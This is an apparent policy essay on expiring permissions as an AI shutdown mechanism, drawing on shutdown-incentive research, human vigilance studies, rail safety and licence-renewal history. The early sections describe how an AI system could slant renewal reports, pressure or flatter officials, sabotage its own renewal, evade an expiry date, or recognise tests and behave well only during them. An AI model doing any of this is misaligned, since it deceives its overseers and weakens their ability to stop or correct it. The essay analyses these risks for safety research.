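Soares and colleagues have a deeper worry about penalties. If a system is penalized for deception but still benefits from changing people's beliefs, it has a reason to look for methods that fall outside the definition of deception. The paper compares this to adding a refrigerator to a toaster that burns bread, when the right repair is to fix the heating. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never has a motive to manipulate people. Several proposals try to do so, but their designers mostly had a stop order in mind, so each needs to be checked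 against a permission that expires.

### Systems with no stake in running

#### Utility indifference

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would try to gain control of the person or the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this. The system has one score for doing its task and another for shutting down properly. The designers add a correction to the second score, so that the system always expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button:

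correction = (expected task score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if someone does).

In the example, a refusal would now be worth 100, the same as a renewal. Leaving the officials alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 100, while slanting the reports gives 95 whether or not they renew. The system therefore won't give up any value to change the decision.

The same mathematics would work if a lapse in permission counted as pressing the button, but it has a side effect. Soares and colleagues proved that, until the button is pressed, such a system acts as if it believed nobody will ever press it. That error is small when the risk is 2 percent, but a system with an expiring permission would plan as if renewal were certain. It might start a six-month project in the last week of its term, and it would have no reason to prepare a handover.

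It also wouldn't put any effort into making its creations stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagine such a system writing the software for construction machinery. If making the machines obey a shutdown command took any extra effort, the system would skip it. It would also have reason to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from just watching the toss. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so by its own calculation it expects 10 points. The equivalent under renewal would be a system that spoils its own renewal application whenever a term has gone badly.

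*Human Control* adds that utility indifference protects the user only under several assumptions, including that the human stays vigilant. Overseers may fail to pay attention even if the system doesn't interfere with them.

#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to allow human oversight because it tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

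Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows the plan's true value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot keeps its off switch working because the human's decision depends on information the robot lacks.

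The benefit of waiting depends on the human deciding for a reason. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about what anyone wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

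In the game, the human always makes a decision, so there is no default. Adding one changes the result. Let *a* be the chance that the overseer looks at the plan. If silence lets the plan go ahead, waiting is worth 6*a* + 2(1 − *a*). This is never less than 2, the value of bypassing the overseer, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If silence stops the plan, waiting is worth only 6*a*, so the robot does better by bypassing its overseer when *a* is below 1/3. A lapse that happens because nobody looked doesn't reflect a judgment about the plan, so even a well-meaning system has a reason to evade an expiry date if it believes that its overseers rarely look.

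Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, doubts that people will make good renewal decisions. They may misjudge an AI system, or judge it correctly and keep it running anyway because it's useful.

#### Incomplete preferences

A system that is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer the long one if it is made slightly better. Thornley looks for a lack of preference that survives such changes, and illustrates it with ice cream. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Preferences like these are incomplete, because no single ranking of the three flavors fits them.

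Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a productive month to an idle month, but it chooses at random between any one-month run and any two-month run. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, it won't accept a loss to change how long it runs. In the example, influencing the officials leaves the system 5 worse off whether it stops this term or continues. An agent trained this way compares the options length by length, so it leaves the officials alone, while an ordinary maximizer would influence them.

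The proof covers only ways of influencing shutdown that take some effort or resources. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always does. But when a system drafts its own renewal file, a flattering sentence may take no more effort than a frank one, and then nothing in the system's preferences rules out flattery.

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so that an agent can still take care to avoid accidents. A trash-collecting robot, for example, would wait for a gap in traffic rather than risk being hit by a car. But a dead-man's switch stops a system when a signal fails to arrive. Unless the designers also count the expiry of a chip license as shutdown, the system might try to avoid it as it would an accident. The simplest fix would be to send the system an explicit stop signal at the end of the term, just before the chips halt.

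These agents are also reckless. Thornley describes one that can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1 percent chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 percent chance. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. It steals because, however long it runs, stealing earns it a dollar more. Thornley replies that people could still shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. But the threat of non-renewal wouldn't deter such a system from misbehaving, because removing its motive to corrupt the renewal decision also removes its motive to behave well to get renewed.

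*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) describes the closest experiment to stopping by default. Simple agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and each game ended after a set number of moves unless the agent stepped on a button that delayed the end. During training, the reward for coins fell whenever an agent kept choosing games of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length while still collecting coins.

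The researchers then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in a similar way, and tested them on new problems in which they could sacrifice some of their score to make a later shutdown more likely. Training lowered the average probability that they would do so from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. In an earlier version, where the model was told outright that it could influence a human overseer, the rate fell from 91 to 47 percent. That's a large improvement, but 47 percent would still be far too high for an authority deciding whether to renew. When influencing shutdown didn't lower its score, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent about doing it, which is a small example of the flattery problem. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when the theory would have allowed it.

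Thorstad objects that these agents give up value, because a system that could do much more good by running longer won't try to keep running. This is less of a loss under a renewal rule, where people already decide whether the system keeps running.

#### Shutdown-seeking AI

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would make it hard for the system to shut itself down, and would shut it down in return for useful work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, and the developers would know that it had become dangerous.

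Goldstein and Robinson's scheme, which uses shutdown as the AI system's reward, assumes that the system runs by default, because shutdown works as a reward only if the system wouldn't get it anyway. A dead-man's switch shuts the system down at the end of each term unless people renew its permission, so a system that wanted only shutdown could sit idle until its permission lapsed, or misbehave so that nobody renewed it. It would still have a motive to influence officials, but now to stop them from renewing its permission. The scheme could still work if good work brought something that a lapse doesn't, such as an earlier or permanent shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson warn, however, that a system seeking only a temporary shutdown might set up defenses to protect itself while it is off.

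An AI system that wants to be shut down would have reasons to manipulate people into stopping it. One remedy is a slow shutdown, which gradually cuts a misbehaving system's computing power until it can barely act, but doesn't give it the complete shutdown it wants.

Conitzer's version keeps an ordinary task as a second goal. The system sits inside two nested enclosures, with a shutdown button between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so a system with any worrying ability could get out of it and reach the button. For example, a single visit to a particular public website could trigger shutdown, so a system that gained free access to the internet would use it to turn itself off.

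Conitzer needs four strong assumptions to prove that this prevents dangerous AI. Opening the inner enclosure must take less ability than any dangerous level. Developers must test a system that can open the inner enclosure but is not yet dangerous before they build a stronger one. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop. Conitzer doubts the last assumption, since people might strengthen the enclosure and switch the system back on. An expiring permission also depends on people showing similar restraint after it lapses. It would also make the alarm less reliable, because a system that expected to stop soon anyway might not try to escape.

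### Tests that select for good test-takers

If renewal depends on passing tests, repeated renewal gradually removes unsafe systems that can't recognize tests and keeps those that can. Suppose 90 of 100 systems are safe and always pass. Of the ten unsafe ones, five recognize tests and behave well during them, while the other five fail half the time. After five rounds, all five that recognize tests are still running, while the expected number of other unsafe systems has fallen from 5 to 5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.16.

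The tests have cut the share of unsafe systems from 10 percent to about 5 percent. But further rounds of the same test will find almost nothing, and the clean record will look more and more reassuring. The problem gets worse if developers retrain each system that fails until it passes, because some of that training may teach it to recognize a test.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumes that its models sometimes recognize tests, and says they may do so more often than the company believes. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal doesn't help with this problem, because a dangerous system could imitate a safe one while it is in the laboratory.

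Publishing the renewal date makes it easier to watch for lobbying, but it also lets the system and the company know when to behave well. An authority could publish its decision date but keep its test dates secret, or judge the system largely on randomly chosen records of its ordinary work. Neither approach would catch a system that behaves well until the stakes are high enough.

### The power to refuse

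A renewal rule also gives the renewing authority power over the system and the company behind it. A preference for running could lead a system to obey a corrupt official, as well as to corrupt an honest one. In the example, the system would accept a loss of up to 10 to remove a 10 percent risk of refusal. An official who could make refusal certain could demand anything that meant a loss of less than 100 for the system, such as confidential information about its users or slanted advice to the official's rivals.

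Officials who can issue stop orders can make threats too, but to carry them out they need a written order and legal grounds, which the Commerce Department found in export controls when it acted against Anthropic. An official who controls renewal can carry out a threat by not processing the renewal, which looks the same as an ordinary delay.

A system trained to be neutral about how long it runs would be hard to threaten in this way, since it wouldn't make concessions to avoid a lapse. Its owner could still be threatened. Conitzer acknowledges a similar limit to the nested enclosures. Even if they worked as well as hoped, people would still have to work out how best to direct an advanced AI and how its effects on society would depend on who controls it.

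Requiring officials to justify a refusal would help guard against wrongful refusals, but if the system keeps running until they prove their grounds, it is running by default again, which defeats the purpose of the switch. The draft AI Kill Switch Act handles a similar problem by letting a company challenge a shutdown order while the system stays off. A renewal rule could do the same, with officials giving their reasons after the permission lapses and a court able to order a fresh decision. An honest company would still lose some weeks of business whenever the authority was wrong, and a corrupt official could use the threat of that loss as leverage.

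## Whether people keep examining what they repeatedly approve

An official who is neither corrupt nor deceived can still renew an unsafe system's permission by signing without looking. No renewal scheme for AI has run long enough for anyone to measure *r*, the probability in the attention model that overseers who haven't looked will sign anyway. The nearest evidence comes from people who repeatedly give other kinds of approval, such as train drivers, doctors, and programmers who supervise AI agents.

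### What an approval rate can't show

An office can approve nearly every application without rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Suppose 100 AI systems come up for renewal and the authority's staff find problems with 30 of them. Twelve companies withdraw their applications, and the other eighteen fix the fault or accept limits on how they use the system. The board then approves all 88 remaining applications, so its approval rate is 100 percent even though the examination changed what happened to 30 systems.

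A few refusals don't prove that a reviewer is examining the systems. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 applications, and exactly 5 of the 100 systems are unsafe. One reviewer refuses the five unsafe systems, while the other refuses the five with incomplete forms. If incomplete forms have nothing to do with safety, the second reviewer catches an average of only 0.25 unsafe systems, despite having the same approval rate.

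Planting files with serious known faults among the real ones tests whether a reviewer still catches them. A reviewer who normally catches 80 percent of such faults has less than a 1 percent chance of missing three in a row (0.2³ = 0.008), so a short run of misses is strong evidence that something is wrong. The reviewer may not have read the files, which is rubber-stamping, or may have read them and not understood the faults.

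Review times are easier to collect, but they have to cover everyone involved. An official who signs a 400-page file after twenty minutes can't have read it all, but their staff may have worked on it for a month. Approval rates are another sign. If an authority renews systems with poor test results as readily as systems with good ones, the results aren't affecting its decisions.

### Looking for something rare

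In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later studies found the same pattern in many other tasks, and the decline was often complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

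Grier and colleagues (2003) concluded that watching takes effort, and that this effort accounts for people's declining performance better than the idea that repetition makes them mindless. They compared an ordinary watching task with one designed to make responding routine, in which people pressed a button for every common event and held back for the rare one. Performance declined in both, and people found both equally demanding and stressful. If Grier and colleagues are right, the decline is a kind of tiredness, and someone who makes one decision a month has time to recover between decisions.

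People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a separate problem that rest may not fix. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's later experiments suggested that people could still tell the images apart equally well when targets were rare, but demanded more evidence before reporting one.

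Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people had fallen into a fast rhythm of answering "no" and pressed "no" by mistake. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, closer to baggage X-rays, people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

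The effect also appears among professionals doing their ordinary work. Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal caseload of an American screening program, where about 3 women in 1,000 have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the planted cancers. Radiologists who read the same cases in a laboratory, where half of them showed cancer, missed 12 percent. The study tested skilled readers on files with planted faults, so it resembles license renewal more than Mackworth's dial test does.

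Some of this leniency is reasonable. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as common in unsafe AI systems as in safe ones. If half of all systems were unsafe, an official who saw the sign should be 91 percent sure that this one was. If only one system in a hundred is unsafe, the official should be about 9 percent sure:

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

Under a rule that requires 90 percent confidence in safety, the official could properly renew despite the warning, so renewing is not proof of rubber-stamping. The harm comes when the same expectation of safety leads officials to stop checking for the warning sign, because they would then also miss a sign that was a thousand times as common in unsafe systems as in safe ones.

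### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The doctor can cancel the prescription or override the alert. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts, depending on the study.

Clinicians often have good reason to override a prescribing alert. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined outpatient prescribing in 2014 and found that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The rest still amount to many ignored warnings, but treating every override as careless would overstate the carelessness about twofold.

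Jessica Ancker and colleagues looked for the cause in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent for each additional reminder they received in one visit. It also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. A heavy workload by itself made no clear difference, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to a newly introduced alert as the months passed. Repetition without new information seems to have caused the decline. A renewal file that copies most of last term's text would resemble those repeated reminders.

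Computer security warnings show a similar pattern. Using brain scans, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that the visual response to a warning drops sharply the second time a person sees it. People still heed many warnings, however. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and reported in 2013 that Google Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of warnings about faulty website certificates, while Firefox users clicked through 33 percent. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software or fake websites. A prompt's design and how often it turns out to be a false alarm both affect whether people heed it, so a poor record with one kind of prompt doesn't mean that all prompts fail.

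### Drivers who press the pedal asleep

Railways have run the closest test of a dead-man's switch for decades. The German Sifa requires regular presses from the train driver, which were meant to show that the driver is alert. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers at the University of Marburg investigated whether they do.

For *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983), Peter, Fuchs and colleagues began by interviewing about 50 drivers. The drivers said drowsiness was fairly common, and some described colleagues who snored with their eyes closed and still pressed the pedal several times before the warning horn sounded. Operating the pedal became instinctive after a few days and "second nature" after several months. Most drivers pressed it every 10 to 20 seconds, well ahead of the deadline, and kept up the rhythm while concentrating on something else.

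The researchers then put volunteers in a dark, silent chamber with an original Sifa pedal and horn for 160 minutes. The volunteers kept their eyes closed while scalp electrodes recorded their brain waves. One person had long stretches of very low alertness, down to light sleep, but kept pressing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never triggered a warning. This was possible because the person became more alert for a few seconds shortly before each press, then less alert again.

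Peter and colleagues published only sample recordings and wrote that the results did not yet allow general conclusions. But the finding fits earlier work by the same group. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (1977), Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues found that drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them work the device correctly when their alertness is low.

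A later experiment compared twelve train drivers who knew the Sifa with twelve truck drivers who didn't, under the same extreme monotony. Nine of the train drivers reached light sleep at least once, compared with four of the truck drivers. Yet the train drivers performed better on the device, with fewer warning horns per episode of light sleep. All three errors serious enough to have stopped a train came from the truck drivers. Practice had taught the train drivers to keep signalling that they were alert even when they weren't.

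Staff who have prepared twenty renewals know which headings the file needs and which phrases satisfy a lawyer, so they could produce a file that looks careful without examining the system again.

Niki Mok, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that lapses of alertness or attention caused 49 percent of the incidents in which British trains passed a stop signal. Drivers who were incapacitated or asleep caused another 4 percent. These figures suggest that a device that detects only incapacity can miss many of the lapses that lead to such incidents.

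A 1997 collision at Beresfield, north of Sydney, shows an inattentive crew passing the test. The NSW Department of Transport's account, *Coal Train Collision*, gives the timing from the locomotive's data recorder:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:30:15 | The coal train passes a yellow caution signal without slowing |
| 6:30:54 | Someone in the cab resets the alertness device |
| 6:31:20 | Someone resets it again |
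| 6:31:46 | The train passes a red stop signal |
| 6:32:02 | The driver applies the emergency brakes |
| 6:32:25 | The train hits a stationary coal train at 50 km/h |

The driver had waved back to the driver of a passing train a few minutes earlier, so he was not unconscious. The investigators thought he was probably in a state of fatigue in which people can do simple, familiar tasks but can't react quickly to anything unusual. Either he or the second crew member could reset the device, and the recorder didn't show which of them had. Both were on their fifth consecutive shift, mostly nights and afternoons.

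The investigators concluded that the device detected only a substantial loss of consciousness. They wanted one that required the driver to acknowledge each caution or stop signal, so that the response would depend on conditions on the track. The old device accepted the same press whether the signal ahead was green or red. A renewal has the same defect if the official can sign it without citing anything from this term's evidence.

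### Waterfall

The driver who collapsed near Waterfall in January 2003 had a simpler device than the Sifa. He had to keep a foot pedal in its middle position, and the brakes would come on if he pressed too lightly or too hard. For the official investigation, NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, three police officers of about his height and weight acted unconscious in a train simulator. The weight of their legs alone could keep the pedal in place, and tests on a real train confirmed this. The investigators estimated that this could happen with drivers above about 110 kilograms, and he weighed about 118. They concluded that his legs had probably held the pedal in place while the train accelerated to 117 km/h and overturned on a curve, killing him and six passengers.

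The railway had known about the flaw for fourteen years. In November 1988, the year the trains entered service, an instructor wrote to the project manager that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer at first couldn't reproduce the problem, but conceded in 1991 that it could happen with a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. Risk assessments and letters followed, but nobody corrected the pedal.

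Meanwhile, the pedal kept passing its inspections. Drivers tested it every day before taking a train out. Engineers checked it every 90 days and, as far as the records show, did so by pressing it until a light came on. These checks confirmed that the pedal responded to a foot, but they couldn't have detected that it also responded to an unconscious driver's foot. Safety tests have the same limitation when an AI system recognizes that it is being tested, because they show how it behaves during a test and not how it behaves otherwise.

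Some drivers defeated the pedal deliberately. Investigators sampled 29 cars at random and found marks under the driver's desk in all of them, consistent with a wedged flag stick. In eight of the cars, someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to improve the grip. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely source. There was no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had defeated the pedal.

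The guard at the other end of the train was supposed to be the second line of defense, but he neither called the driver nor applied the emergency brakes in time. The investigators list several reasons, including fatigue, poor training and a culture in which guards hesitated to challenge drivers. He had also traveled with this driver before and knew him to be cautious. At least 37 percent of trains had exceeded the speed limit on that stretch earlier in the month and finished their journeys safely, so a fast train there did not feel unusual.

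The railway's certificates for drivers and guards come closest to license renewal. Staff had to renew them every two years and pass a practical assessment at least every twelve months. The database had no field for assessment results, so the investigators could not tell whether anyone had ever failed. The railway also didn't link certificates to its rosters, so a driver whose certificate had lapsed could go on driving. Investigators had recommended closing that gap after a derailment in 2001, but the railway had not done so.

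A device requiring a regular response, like those already fitted to some other trains in the state, would probably have saved the train. A consultant's report for the official inquiry concluded that it would have applied the brakes in time. Making the signal harder to give by accident therefore helps when the operator collapses, but the Marburg recordings and the Beresfield crash show that it helps much less when the operator responds out of habit.

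### Permission prompts for AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents now make a very large number of approval decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93 percent of the prompts according to an early figure recounted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and 97 percent by August 2026 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

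Neither figure proves anything alone, since most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a planted-fault test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

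Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automatic check, a program that blocks risky actions. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People were a poor backup to the program as well as a poor first check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding them would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

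Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They can't have forgotten in an afternoon which commands are dangerous, so the drop suggests they were paying less attention. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, which may explain part of the drop. Most of the failure was present from the start, when testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

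The study has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic sells the automatic check that performed better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. People guarding their own files might look harder. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Users' settings provide less artificial evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. This resembles a boater tying the cut-off cord to the boat, which leaves the engine running if the boater falls overboard.

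Users also steadily come to trust AI agents more as they gain experience, according to an earlier Anthropic study of its users, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A summary on jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI research, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. Some of the experienced users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later turned it on.

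The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* interprets this as a change in how they supervise, from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it means the agent keeps running unless someone stops it.

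Claude Code can present a whole plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Users often reject a plan only because they want something different, so the 39 percent doesn't measure safety review. But the difference is encouraging for renewal, because it shows that people who approve some requests automatically still examine others when the requests are infrequent, the document is readable and they care about the answer.

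### From seconds to years

A driver who presses a pedal every 15 seconds does it 1,920 times in an eight-hour shift. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. An official who renews one AI license a year probably has a file, a meeting and weeks to prepare. None of the experiments tested a decision like the official's, and findings about tired attention may not apply to it. The performance of Mackworth's observers declined within half an hour because they couldn't rest, whereas an official can stop reading and return the next day.

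Performance does not always decline during repetitive work. In the rail study *Detecting cognitive underload in train driving*, participants doing a monotonous laboratory task sometimes slipped into an automatic mode, responding faster just before they made an error. However, their performance did not worsen over time, although the researchers had predicted it would.

Long intervals between renewals help officials stay attentive only if they have few systems to review. An authority that renewed 40 systems every month would make 480 decisions a year, about two every working day, and its staff would begin to examine each one less carefully, as doctors do with repeated alerts. Shorter terms limit how long a refused system can keep running, but they also make renewal more like holding down a dead-man's pedal, which people can do without thinking.

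Rarity carries over with less doubt, because it doesn't depend on speed. Longer intervals may even make it worse. Suppose an official reviews ten systems a year for five years, and one review in a hundred concerns an unsafe system. The chance that the official never meets one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Most such officials would leave the job without ever having a good reason to refuse. The radiologists sometimes saw real cancers and could learn from cases they had missed. An official who wrongly renews a system that happens to cause no harm that year never learns of the mistake.

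Trust built on past success should carry over too. The Waterfall guard had this trust, and the Claude Code users who stopped checking each step probably have it as well. Such trust tends to reduce the checking that could uncover rare dangers, which a clean record can't rule out.

The other large difference from the pedal is that a committee may decide, which could help or hurt. The Beresfield investigators warned that two people who share a task may each do less because the other is there, though they found no evidence that this had happened in that cab. Suppose a lone official would read the renewal file 90 percent of the time, while each of five committee members, counting on the others, would read it 40 percent of the time. The chance that at least one member has read it is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92, barely above the lone official's 90 percent. The chance that a majority has read it is only about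 32 percent, so a member who found a fault would usually have to persuade colleagues who had not opened the file.

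## What happened when laws and licences had to be renewed

Governments have put expiry dates on laws, licences and charters for more than two centuries. The record shows how often officials refuse to renew them, what officials get in return for agreeing, and how the holders of a permission try to keep it. It is an imperfect test of a dead-man's switch, because most of these permissions could lapse without any machine stopping.

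| Case | Term | Renewals | Refusals and lapses | What the reviewers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | 1 year | 47 | None | Nothing |
| US broadcast licenses | 3 years at first, now 8 | Tens of thousands | About 140 stations lost licenses from 1934 to 1978 | Little |
| US nuclear plants | 40 years, then up to 20 at a time | Most reactors | None on safety grounds | Programs to manage aging parts |
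| Texas state agencies | Usually 12 years | Most of 603 reviews | 42 abolished, 54 more abolished and moved or merged | Most of what reviewers asked for |
| Section 215 of the Patriot Act | Weeks to 5 years | 9 | Brief lapse in 2015, final lapse in 2020 | An end to bulk phone records in 2015 |
| US cybersecurity information law | 10 years, then months | Short extensions only | Two lapses | Nothing |
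| EU economic sanctions on Russia | 6 months | More than 20 by the end of 2025 | None | Concessions to single governments |
| Second Bank of the United States | 20 years | 0 | Veto in 1832, expiry in 1836 | Not applicable |

### Renewed by habit

A US president who declares a national emergency gains access to special powers. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 provisions of federal law that grant them, including one that allows the president to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. In 1976 Congress tried to limit these powers with three safeguards, which the government watchdog group POGO lists in its fact sheet *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. An emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end one at any time without the president's signature, and Congress would consider every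 six months whether to do so.

The yearly expiry is the only safeguard left in regular use, and the president, who benefits from the powers, controls it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down Congress's power to act without the president's signature, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts. Congress has met only a handful of times for its six-monthly reviews, according to POGO's *The Sweeping Presidential Powers Allowed by National Emergencies*. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies from 1979 to June 2026. Congress ended one of them, the COVID-19 emergency, in 2023.

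The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has kept the emergency going (Little, 2025). Trump renewed it for the 47th time on November 3, 2026. The White House's notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), gives the reason in one sentence, saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still carrying out agreements from January 1981. Later that month, PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026) reported electricity cuts in Iran. The notice does not mention a military confrontation, and its reason would have applied in almost any year since 1981.

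Other renewals look equally automatic. In 2003 President Bush declared an emergency to protect a development fund for Iraq. President Obama ended that protection in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it again in May 2026. A separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued its renewal notice late, but the Brennan Center still lists it as continuous.

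Presidents let emergencies lapse when little depends on them. At least five on the list ended, or seem to have ended, because no president continued them. One concerned the 2009 flu pandemic, and another protected Russian property that a newer emergency already covered. Most of the other emergencies on the list support economic sanctions. Goitein writes that presidents have used the main sanctions law as a general tool of foreign policy since Congress passed it in 1977, although it requires an emergency. Letting such an emergency lapse would undercut the sanctions that rest on it, so renewing it is easier.

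The Brennan Center wants national emergencies to end after about 30 days unless Congress approves them, and wants Congress to approve every renewal. That would take the decision away from the president, who benefits from the emergency powers. But the Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* lists 48 emergencies in force, so Congress would face almost one renewal a week, and it has already neglected the reviews it is required to do. The Brennan Center also says that a vote in Congress probably wouldn't solve the problems with sanctions.

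Renewal can begin as a contest and turn into an entitlement, as it did in American broadcasting. From 1934, radio stations, and later television stations, held licences for up to three years. At renewal, anyone could apply for the same frequency, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would compare the applicants. In 1969 the FCC took a Boston television channel from its operator and gave it to a rival. Broadcasters protested that no one would invest in a station they might lose every three years.

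The commission then developed a "renewal expectancy", which gave extra credit to an incumbent with a good record. A federal appeals court accepted it in 1982. In 1996 Congress lengthened the licence term to eight years and barred the FCC from considering a rival until it had refused to renew the incumbent's licence. The broadcasters' argument was reasonable, because stations need studios and staff that take years to pay off. But the change removed the rival applicant, who had the strongest motive to find fault with the incumbent, and the commission now had to weigh each station against having no station on that channel.

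Refusals were rare even before that. Researchers who went through the FCC's records counted 142 stations that lost their licenses between 1934 and 1978, including some whose licenses the commission revoked mid-term. One of the best-known cases depended on outsiders. In 1964 the United Church of Christ had volunteers record a week of programs on WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi, to document how it treated its Black viewers. The FCC renewed the license anyway, first for one year and then for three. An appeals court ruled in 1966 that viewers had a right to take part in the case, and in 1969 it threw out the renewal.

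### Renewed after real work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely refuses renewals either, but its reviews change how plants operate. A reactor's first license lasts 40 years, and the owner can then apply to extend it by up to 20 years at a time. The NRC approved the first extension, for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, in 2000. It has since renewed the licenses of most American reactors, and some have permission to run for 80 years.

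The review concentrates on aging. Owners must show how they will detect and manage wear in parts they don't routinely replace, such as the reactor vessel, buried pipes and electrical cables. NRC staff inspect the plant, and an independent advisory committee of engineers examines the case. The owner's commitments become part of the basis for the license. The NRC has apparently never refused a reactor's renewal on safety grounds, but some owners have withdrawn. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was to be the first plant to apply. Preparations for its review drew attention to brittle steel in its reactor vessel, and the owner closed it in 1992.

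These reviews have had weak spots. In 2007 the NRC's inspector general found that staff had repeated parts of some companies' applications almost word for word in their own reports, which made it hard to tell whether anyone had checked the claims. In 2022 the commission decided that its environmental review for the Turkey Point plant in Florida had been inadequate, and it took back the additional 20 years it had granted in 2019. Because it had granted the extension so early, the reactors' earlier licenses still had a decade left, and they could keep running while staff redid the review. The NRC restored the extension in 2024.

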